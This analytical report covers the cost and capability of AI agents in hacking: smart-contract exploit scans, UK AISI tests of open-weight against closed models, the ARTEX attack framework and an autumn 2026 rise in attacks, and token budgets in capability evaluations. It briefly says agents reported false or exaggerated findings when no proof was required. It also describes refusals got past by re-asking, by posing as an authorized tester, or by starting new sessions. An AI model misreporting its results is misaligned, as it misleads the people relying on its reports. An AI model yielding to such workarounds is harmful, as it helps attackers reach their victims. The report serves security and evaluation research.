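The $100,000 probably refers to bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to people who report flaws. Wiz Research and Irregular list bounties for eight of the ten cases, which add up to $92,300, or $80,300 without the one the agents failed to solve. A bounty reflects what a report is worth to the company, not the labor behind it. Some of those flaws may have taken a person an afternoon to find, and others weeks of mostly fruitless searching. The comparison is between what it cost to run the model for a success and what a company paid for a finished report, so it doesn't show how much cheaper a break-in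 has become for a criminal.

Each agent also knew that its website had a flaw and that a hidden piece of text would prove success. The companies observed that without such proof, agents reported false findings and exaggerated minor ones. When an agent received the whole group of websites and had to decide where to look, it found fewer flaws and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. That was still under $10, but every website in the group had a flaw. In the scan of smart contracts, almost no contracts had one, and each flaw found cost about 1,400 times as much as a single run.

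Goldman concludes that criminals no longer need to choose their targets carefully. Wiz Research and Irregular are more cautious and write that scanning at scale "requires a different cost calculation". Their cost per success excludes the expense of building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying anyone to direct it.

They also had an agent investigate a real incident to find out how an intruder had entered a customer's system. After about an hour and some 500 tool calls it had found nothing, because it kept to the few starting points it had received. A human investigator searched more widely and found the entry point in about five minutes. This is one case, better instructions might have helped the agent, and the models are from 2025. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI as of April 2026 had made hacking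 skills much more widely available than the previous year's models had.

### Whether owners can scan first

An owner can also run the same scan for $1.22 before releasing a contract, when a flaw is still easy to correct. Xiao and colleagues built SCONE-bench so that developers can use it this way.

In the scan, about one contract in 1,425 had a flaw that GPT-5 could exploit. Paying $1.22 to scan a contract is therefore worthwhile for its owner if a theft would cost at least $1,738, the same amount a thief needs to break even. Any contract worth scanning for a thief is also worth scanning for its owner, and cheaper inference lowers both thresholds equally.

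Gervais and Zhou are more pessimistic. They estimate that if one contract in a thousand is vulnerable, attackers profit when a flaw is worth $6,000, while defenders need $60,000. But their defenders include outside researchers who search other people's contracts for bounties, and a bounty of a tenth of the money at risk would roughly account for the tenfold gap. An owner who protects the full amount and has only one contract to check is in a better position.

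Huang, Ji and colleagues object that defenders have to check every reported flaw by hand, while an attacker needs only one that works. This matters less for flaws that allow theft, because the contract's owner can run the attack in a simulation and ignore any report whose attack fails. But an owner may not bother, since the money often belongs to customers. Xiao and colleagues got no answer from one developer and found no way to contact the other.

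A scan before release also protects only against the models available at the time. Over one year, the share of recently robbed contracts in SCONE-bench that agents could exploit rose from 2% to 56%. A contract that passed a scan at the start of that year could fail one at the end, and by then its owner often can't change it. Only 153 of the 541 contracts in CyberChainBench were designed to let the owner replace the code. Attackers can scan the rest again whenever a better or cheaper model comes out.

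For contracts already in use, speed matters as well as cost. Gervais and Zhou compared how long their agent took with how long real flaws had stayed open before someone exploited them. With OpenAI's o3-pro, a defender who started as soon as the flaw appeared would have demonstrated it before the attack in 46.5% of cases. After a week's delay, the share fell to 21%. Regular scans would help, but each one costs money, so defenders who scan often benefit from cheaper inference too.

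Huang, Ji and colleagues propose making flaws harder to find instead. Their system splits a contract across several addresses. The source code stays public, but an agent has to work out how the parts connect. In tests on 387 contracts with known flaws, agents correctly identified 6.6% of the flaws, down from 23.5%. If each attempt cost the same as before, a thief would pay about 3.6 times as much per flaw found, but one year of falling prices could cancel that increase. The system would also slow down volunteers who search other people's contracts, like the one who rescued the money exposed by the larger of the two flaws that GPT-5 found.

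## Cheap open-weight models in UK government hacking tests

Someone searching software for flaws can avoid a provider's safeguards by using an open-weight model instead of a closed one, whose parameters are private. Open-weight models are also often much cheaper to run, so their value to an attacker depends mainly on how well they hack. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public comparison of open and closed models. The best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

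### Short tasks and long attacks

AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 suit people with a technical background but little experience in security, and the hardest eight usually require someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

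GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. The main one, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

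GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled at about the same point as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro had equalled Opus 4.5 on short tasks, but on this long one it didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are few ranges. The results also don't show whether a model stalls because it can't perform the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, suggests the broader explanation that open-weight models can look strong but generalize less well than closed ones.

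Safeguards hardly affected the results. V4-Pro refused some narrow tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI got past these refusals by asking again a few times. AISI didn't tune its setup for the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated their abilities.

### What the runs cost

AISI compared each open-weight model with the closed model it had matched on the narrow tasks. The last column shows how many times more the closed model cost.

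| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 | 1.8 |
| Range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | 71 |
| Task that both always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Task that both always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 |

The last two rows cover different sets of tasks, because each includes only the tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. V4-Pro's $0.28 should therefore be compared with $12.50, not $15.17.

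Neither model failed on these tasks, so the ratio also applies to cost per success. V4-Pro did work for 28 cents that had cost $12.50 with one of the best closed models eight months earlier. The cost fell much faster than general price trends, but this comparison is the most favorable one for a cheap model because it leaves out every task on which the model sometimes fails.

These amounts are based on the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers. V4-Pro's range run works out at 1.2 cents per million tokens. Most of those tokens are probably repeated input, which providers sell at a discount. Attackers who want to stay off DeepSeek's servers would have to rent or buy machines large enough for the model. They would also have to pay for idle time, a cost that a provider can spread over many customers.

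### Why a cheap run may not be a cheap success

AISI reported no completed attack by V4-Pro on The Last Ones, so the $1.19 is the price of a failed attack. Small differences in reliability matter more in a long attack. If each of the 32 steps succeeds with the same probability p, and one failed step ruins the run, the whole attack succeeds with probability p³². The table shows the cost per completed attack if every run, successful or not, costs the full amount.

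| Reliability per step | Attacks completed | Cost at $85 per run | Cost at $1.19 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 72% | $117 | $1.64 |
| 95% | 19% | $439 | $6.14 |
| 90% | 3.4% | $2,475 | $35 |
| 80% | 0.08% | $107,000 | $1,502 |

A cheap model with 90% reliability per step would still cost less per completed attack than an expensive one with 99% ($35 compared with $117). At 80%, it would cost almost 13 times as much as the expensive one. Real agents can often retry a step, which makes them more reliable than in this calculation. But if one step is beyond the model's ability, it won't complete the attack however many times it runs.

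Ten runs are too few to tell these cases apart. A model that completes one attack in a hundred has a 90% chance of completing none in ten. At $1.19 per run, such a model would cost $119 per completed attack, about the same as a model that costs $85 per run and succeeds seven times in ten. In a real network, the 99 failed attempts might well alert someone, but The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

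Soon afterwards, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed the range in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attack, which it finished in one of its ten runs, while the strongest closed models had finished in six or seven. They conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and provides the initial access.

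K3 did worse at writing exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found a similar pattern. K3 was much more reliable over long attacks than GLM-5.2, which solved nothing in the same set of challenges, but K3 solved nothing in a harder set.

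Success on a hard target can still be expensive. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working exploits. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000, which would pay for more than 800 of V4-Pro's range runs.

### Spending more on attack and on defense

If a cheap model fails, an attacker can let it run longer. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured how much this helps. Models were given 39 hacking challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark drawn from competitions where solvers must find a hidden piece of text. Each model tried every challenge three times, for a total of 117 attempts, with a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt in most runs. To see how the models would have done with a smaller budget, Kassianik and colleagues rescored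 the finished attempts, counting any that had cost more than $0.80 as failures.

| Model and limit per attempt | Challenges solved | Average tool calls | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, $2.10 | 94.1% | 20.6 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, $2.10 | 86.4% | 144.7 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, $0.80 | 76.1% | 95.9 | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, $2.10 | 76.2% | 23.8 | $1.06 |

Kassianik and colleagues report costs three times those in the table because they divide the total cost of all three rounds by the average number of challenges solved in one round.

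Most models solved nearly everything they could within about 50 tool calls, such as commands to run. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a small open-weight model, was still solving new challenges after more than 800 calls. An attacker can therefore partly make up for a weaker model by letting it make many more attempts. But raising the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 added 12 successes for about $18, or $1.50 each, over four times the average cost of the earlier ones.

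With the same limit, GPT-5.5 solved more challenges than the lower-priced DeepSeek model and cost less per success, because it needed a seventh as many tool calls. DeepSeek's advantage for an attacker was that it never refused. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of its 117 attempts, and Claude Fable 5 refused them all. Sol's score rose from 9.4% to 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. Other things may have changed between the runs, but the difference suggests that Sol's low score had little to do with ability.

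To test defensive work, Kassianik and colleagues used BOTS v1, a public exercise from the software company Splunk. The agent searches a fictional company's records to investigate a defaced website and a ransomware attack, and answers 31 questions worth a total of 10,300 points. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points with 603 tool calls. DeepSeek v4 Flash earned 73.0% with 4,450 calls. When the researchers doubled its spending limit to $4.20, it earned 73.9%, which is well within the margin of error.

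Kassianik and colleagues conclude that defensive work depends more on choosing the right searches than on the size of the budget. Their clearest example is weaker evidence than it seems, because DeepSeek's total bill fell from $43.50 to $39.29 when its limit doubled, so the experiment compares two runs of similar cost. Spending beyond $0.80 per question did raise GPT-5.5's score, from 74.1% to 81.0%. The comparison between models supports their conclusion better, since Opus 4.8 scored far higher than either DeepSeek run for less money.

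The defensive scores also partly reflect memory. BOTS v1 has been public for years, and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points from the questions alone, without any records. For 23 of the 31 questions, the agents also received answers from earlier in the investigation, which real investigators would have to work out for themselves. The costs leave out the computers that store the records and the people who check the findings.

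If the result holds, cheaper inference helps attackers more than it helps people who investigate break-ins. But defenders as a whole won't necessarily lose out. A company that searches its own software for flaws does much the same work as an attacker, so extra attempts should help it in the same way. Verified access like the researchers' OpenAI account could also let the company use closed models that refuse to help most attackers.

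### Moonshot's attempt to limit misuse

Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that people who have the parameters can often undo this training easily. Developers can also try to keep the model from learning to hack.

Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which cites Reuters, the company removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the environments for reinforcement learning. It wanted to preserve general programming skill and to avoid releasing a model that would extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models exploit real software flaws:

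| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57 percentage points higher than K3. The removal cut about a sixth of that gain, lowering the success rate from 90.5% to 81%. An attacker therefore needs an average of 1.23 attempts per success instead of 1.10, which makes each success only 12% more expensive if attempts cost the same. The removal would protect more than this if the failures are concentrated in a few kinds of flaw that the released model can't exploit at all.

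Programming skill probably explains why so much of the ability survived. According to the company's Kimi blog, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training. It scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A model that can write, run and repair complicated programs can apply much of that skill to exploits, even if it has seen few examples of them. Someone with the model's parameters could also train it further on hacking material, though this would be expensive because there are nearly three trillion of them.

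The removal did better when judged by Moonshot's own aim. Without it, the model would have been the strongest open-weight model in the table. The released version is slightly weaker than DeepSeek's model, which attackers could already use, so its release adds less to what they can do than the rise from 33.3% to 81% suggests. But such restraint protects people only while other developers of open-weight models show it too.

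### How long the lag is

AISI regards the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare. Its length depends on which abilities researchers compare.

The most recent estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index of model ability. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on November 4. It was still the best open-weight model on December 3, and the gap had grown to 93 days because another 29 days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

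Open-weight models seem to lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, on which GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models. Epoch AI puts the average lag on its general index since January 2026 at four months. K3.1 Pro's 93 days may therefore understate its lag in hacking, especially as Moonshot removed some of the relevant training data.

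Leaked test questions may also make the gap look smaller. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

The next gap may differ from these figures. In April 2026 the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its comparison doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. These estimates also measure the gap from the date a closed model becomes public, but its developer may have had the same ability for some time before that. If so, the developer and any defenders it works with have a longer head start than the public dates suggest.

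### Who gains from efficiency

The access effect and the performance effect help explain why such a head start exists. Pilz and colleagues describe a developer's spending on training as I and the efficiency of that spending as the link between money and performance. If E stands for efficiency, a simple version is:

performance = f(E × I)

Here f rises with its input. If E grows tenfold, anyone can reach a given performance for a tenth of the money, which is the access effect. Someone who still spends the original amount reaches a performance of f(10 × E × I), which is the performance effect.

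By the time individuals can afford a dangerous ability, the large companies that had it first have moved further ahead, because the same efficiency gains improved their models too. The basic version of the argument assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone can use the new methods, and that people use only models they trained themselves.

The last assumption does not hold for open-weight models. Their users pay nothing for training, so the access effect is stronger than in the original argument. On AISI's narrow tasks, for example, work that cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 cost 28 cents with a model that anyone can download. The money saved on training also matters far more to a small group than to a government.

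The performance effect applies only partly to cheaper inference. Someone with a fixed budget can run the same model for longer, as happened with DeepSeek v4 Flash in the hacking challenges. But more computation doesn't help once the model is stuck, as seems to have happened to GLM-5.2 at step 11. Getting further then takes a better model, and the best ones still belong to companies that keep them closed. Large companies also have an advantage in inference itself. Pilz and colleagues point out that they can run many more copies of a model to look for threats, even if attackers' models are almost as good.

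A better model does little for defense if the attacker's model is already good enough. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling, the point beyond which extra performance adds almost nothing. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that ordinary hacking no longer needs the best models, and that governments should put less effort into restricting models and more into securing computer systems. Uren also doubts that closed models offer much protection. In one case, a hacker who claimed to be doing authorized tests triggered only ten policy warnings in more than 1,000 sessions with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

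The refusals by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 suggest that newer closed models are stricter, but this gives attackers another reason to use open-weight ones. Uren's argument is strongest for old flaws that owners haven't fixed. Closed models' lead matters more for undiscovered flaws, provided someone uses it to look for them. Pilz and colleagues warn that large developers may have little incentive to build such defenses, and that governments may need to pay them to do so.

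## The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

In November and December 2026, security agencies in Britain and the United States reported that attackers were using AI agents against real organizations, often with cheap open-weight models. In October, Japan's data protection authority had received a sudden, large increase in breach reports. Model prices had been falling for years, but models had also become better at hacking, a free attack tool had come out in August, and officials and companies were watching more closely.

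### What the agencies reported

In late September, software makers were already fixing flaws at a record rate, but Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported no comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that an unprecedented rise in incidents was a real prospect in the coming months. Experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026).

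Three weeks later, in the NCSC post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three of the agency's officials described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Most of the increase may have come in October and November, or victims may have reported late. Press accounts of the post give no count of attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear.

Figures are available for Japan, where companies must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The table combines data from Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

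| Period in 2026 | Reports of unauthorized access | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | under 200 a month | under 7 |
| September | 303 | 10 |
| October 1 to 16 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate of reports rose about fivefold between September and early October. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the total is probably higher. But one attack can lead to many reports, because a break-in at a cloud provider can expose the data of many client companies. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that on November 13 an attack on a single Japanese service, KARTE, led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each had filed a report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the authority received from April to mid-October (2,094). The number of attacks may therefore have risen much less than fivefold. Nippon.com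 also gives no figure for how many of the breaches involved AI, only the general belief that many did.

The American warnings focus on ARTEX, an agentic framework that connects a language model to hacking tools and lets it plan and carry out an attack. Such frameworks were designed for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and find the weak points. According to a November FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), attackers had used ARTEX since at least August. They stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case they compromised customers of a backup service and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 connected accounts. Researchers found over 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed to the internet in early November, although some may have belonged to legitimate testers.

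A second notice, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), followed on December 5. (A Trump administration order prescribes the term "super intelligence" for AI.) It describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI didn't identify the agencies attacked or the people responsible. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

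Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some security companies were turning away clients because they lacked the staff to handle more incidents, but others disagreed that the industry was struggling.

### What attackers paid for reasoning

The NCSC officials did name cost as a factor. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes them as saying that the change was in how quickly and persistently people could attack at low cost, using frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets a program use a model that runs on the provider's machines.

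Each of AISI's runs of 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. A gang that hopes to extort a large sum from one company can easily afford either. One such run against each of 1,000 organizations would cost $1,190 with DeepSeek and $85,000 with Claude. The low price therefore matters most to someone who attacks many targets and expects to fail at most of them. This fits the NCSC's description of agents that probe all of a victim's internet-facing systems in quick succession.

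Real operations can use many more tokens than a single test. *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата* (Antipov, 2026), an article on hackers' use of ARTEX, gives a headline figure of 36 billion tokens, the same number as 360 of AISI's runs. At the rates in those tests, that many tokens would cost about $430 with V4-Pro, $16,600 with GLM-5.2 and $30,600 with Opus 4.6.

Stolen and resold access makes all such estimates doubtful. A thief who uses someone else's account pays nothing. A reseller has to charge less than the list price to attract most buyers, but buyers whom the provider has banned might pay more. Neither the NCSC officials nor the reporters who covered their post give resellers' prices, so an attacker's real cost for a top closed model could be close to zero or above the list price.

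Greater efficiency doesn't save money for an attacker using a stolen account, but it does allow more attacks from each account. A stolen account usually has a spending limit or works only until its owner notices. An account with $1,000 of credit pays for 11 runs at $85 each, or 23 if each run needs half as many tokens.

Johnson goes further and writes that attackers no longer face any meaningful financial constraint when they choose targets. If that is right, the next price cut would matter less than the earlier ones did. Switching from Opus 4.6 to V4-Pro saves almost $84,000 across the 1,000 organizations. Making V4-Pro ten times cheaper would save only another $1,071, which is little compared with the cost of sorting stolen data, negotiating with victims and laundering the proceeds.

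### What attackers ask models to do

The best evidence on AI-assisted attacks predates autumn 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorted each account's activity into the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

Most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks, with 560 (67%) using it to develop malware and about 65% using it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or getting from one compromised machine to others on the same network.

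The price of reasoning matters much more for an agent working inside a network, which can use many millions of tokens, than for writing a malicious script. A 10,000-token script costs 40 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's output price, so a tenfold price cut saves its author 36 cents. Cheaper reasoning would therefore have changed almost nothing for most of the people in the sample.

But their requests were shifting towards more demanding work. Between the first and second halves of the year, developing tools became 12% less common, while looking up the user accounts on a compromised system became 8.9% more common. Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% to 56%, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part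 of the rise. They also report more people of low and middling skill using models in live attacks, as one would expect if newcomers were joining in.

All these people chose a closed model that its provider monitors and that costs far more per token than DeepSeek's. Presumably they cared more about quality than price, or someone else was paying. The sample can't show how common that preference is, because it excludes anyone who preferred a cheap open-weight model.

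### Price, capability, availability and reporting

Falling prices alone do not explain the jump in October well. Even at Roodman and Bye's rate of 13-fold per year, the price of a given ability falls by only about 19% in a month. A cut that small would raise use fivefold only if the elasticity of demand were between 7 and 8, which is implausibly high. A small cut could have a larger effect if it made a whole class of attacks profitable at once, but V4-Pro was already very cheap when AISI published its tests in July.

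Better models partly explain the rise, at least over a longer period. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) refers to the "unrelenting progress" of the most advanced models. But the attackers in autumn often didn't need those models. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, quoted by Johnson, said that many groups were getting by with older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If the safeguards held, the attacker could start a new session and try again. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker only named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to a database.

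The timing fits the spread of free attack software better. According to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, ARTEX, a tool that works with any language model, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in August. The FBI says the tool lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. Its developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and later took it down, but copies and a commercial version continued to circulate.

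Guru and colleagues had already found that such software could matter more than the attacker's range of methods. Their highest-risk case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. Its operators used 30 techniques, no more than dozens of medium-risk accounts did, but they had connected Claude to standard hacking tools so it could carry out much of the attack itself. They had to build that system, whereas by autumn 2026 anyone could download software for the same purpose, although it may not have been as good.

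ARTEX can't explain the whole rise either. The number of monthly reports in Japan had passed 200 in July, before ARTEX was released, and kept rising. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC also named five other frameworks and expects individual tools to come and go.

Some of the increase may come from better detection and reporting. Agents that try everything generate a lot of traffic, so victims are more likely to notice them than a careful human intruder. In its December notice, the FBI tells organizations to look for bursts of requests, accounts created within seconds and the word "artex" in file names. After a public warning like this, companies search their records and may find older break-ins. Japan's regulator also released preliminary figures for the first time that autumn, so there are no earlier preliminary figures to compare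 them with.

The most plausible explanation is that low prices made mass attacks affordable and free software then made them easy. Cheap reasoning was probably necessary for attacks this broad and persistent, but it had been available for months before the sharpest rise.

### More known flaws

Software makers were also finding many more flaws than before. According to Martin, officials took this as evidence that AI was transforming both attack and defense. How much AI helps attackers depends on the share of those flaws they exploit.

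If the number of recorded flaws is growing, a steady share of exploited flaws means that attackers are exploiting more of them. For example, if people record 50,000 flaws in one year and 100,000 in the next, and attackers exploit 1% in both years, the number of exploited flaws doubles from 500 to 1,000. If AI found only obscure flaws of no use to criminals, the number would stay at 500 and the share would fall to 0.5%.

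If experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation by early November, that may be because attackers had had too little time to use the new flaws. Some exploitation also goes unnoticed. The number of exploited flaws is a poor measure of the number of attacks, because attackers can use one flaw for a single break-in or for thousands.

Many of the autumn's attacks wouldn't show up in such a count. The NCSC officials mention weaknesses such as a forgotten key and an unprotected API. These are mistakes in how one organization set up its systems, so public lists of software flaws don't include them.

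### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

In the speech that Martin reported, Horne said that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of software flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Horne added that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

Smaller projects may not be able to keep up, and cheaper reasoning does little about a backlog if people still have to do the repairs. In any week:

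flaws fixed = the smaller of flaws waiting and flaws the maintainers can handle

Suppose a team of volunteers receives ten reports of flaws a week and can repair all ten. A cheaper model then raises the number of reports to forty a week, but the team can still repair only ten. After a year, 1,560 known flaws remain unrepaired, and an attacker who finds one of them can use it the same day. The extra reports help only if they let the team fix more dangerous flaws first, and choosing those flaws also takes time.

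The share rule gives the same result when applied to money. In an invented example, a defender spends $100 on inference to find a flaw and $900 on staff time to repair it, test the repair and install it everywhere. An attacker spends $100 on inference and $100 on everything else. If the price of inference falls by 90%, the defender saves 9% and the attacker saves 45%. The defender would save much more if a model could also write and test the repairs.

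A fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. A cheap model can sometimes turn a published fix into an attack before users have updated, as the Firefox exploits written with GLM 5.3 showed. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned of a coming "patch wave" in which organizations would have to install a rush of updates across all their systems, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

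Installing updates in a hurry is also risky. In November, outages hit Microsoft platforms and several US federal agencies, and officials attributed most of them to technical problems rather than attacks. Johnson writes that widespread patching of flaws found by AI appears to have contributed. Hospitals and banks have good reason to test updates before installing them, and cheaper tokens don't shorten that testing.

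### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. He builds on security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical. Attackers can let an agent experiment on someone else's network without much concern for what it breaks. Defenders who did the same on their own network could shut down the business, and Chismon doesn't think autonomous defensive systems are mature enough to rely on yet. Cheaper reasoning lets attackers make more attempts immediately, while defenders may still need a person to approve each change before they can use the extra reasoning.

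Defenders have some advantages. One patch to a popular program protects every customer who installs it, whereas an attacker has to break into each victim separately. Developers can also scan their software for flaws before releasing it. Each program has a limited number of flaws, so cheap searching could eventually find them all. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the brush that makes such fires dangerous.

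Joyce's comparison works only if people fix flaws faster than programmers add new ones. A large company that controls its own code and can pay for thousands of repairs may well benefit. For volunteer projects with a long backlog and organizations that run old software nobody maintains, a lower price for finding flaws mostly increases the danger until they have more people, or reliable agents, to make the repairs.

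According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses involved in the autumn's attacks were new, and good security practice can prevent nearly everything the agency saw. This matches an earlier assessment, in which the NCSC expected AI to increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes by 2027.

Organizations may not take these measures, even though they are well known. Many had left old weaknesses in place for years without harm, because searching every small company for a forgotten key wasn't worth a criminal's time. An agent can now find such a key in minutes. The NCSC also warns that agents, which are now noisy enough to detect, may become harder to spot if developers design future frameworks for stealth.

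## Safety evaluations and the token budgets they use

The SemCoT paper by He and colleagues warned that efficiency could lead to misuse and could also bring AI systems into use before adequate safety measures exist. Developers and governments rely on capability evaluations to decide on a model's release and safeguards. These evaluations test what the model can do, including harmful things. Falling costs can undermine these tests in several ways. A result goes out of date once attackers can afford longer runs than the testers allowed. A developer may release a model, or users may pass it around, before anyone has tested it properly. Someone may also compress a tested model into a cheaper copy that nobody tests.

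### Token limits in tests

Evaluators limit the tokens, time, steps or money an agent can use, because an agent that gets stuck could otherwise run up costs forever. The exact limit used to matter little, since many models lost track of what they were doing in long tasks and wasted any extra tokens.

In March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular reported that, at least in hacking, newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did. They tested models released by the end of November 2025 with far larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's tests and 1,000 turns in Irregular's. When the record of an agent's work grew too long, software condensed it so that the agent could continue. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the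 models could not do those tasks, yet the runs with the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a reason why a fixed limit hits the hardest tasks. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 programming tasks, the institute compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. The relationship is roughly:

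tokens needed = c × (human time)ˣ, with x between 0.7 and 1

A task that takes a person twice as long takes an agent 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A one-minute job takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. If every task gets the same budget, agents run out of tokens on the longest tasks first, and the failure looks like a lack of ability. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes an expert about 20 hours.

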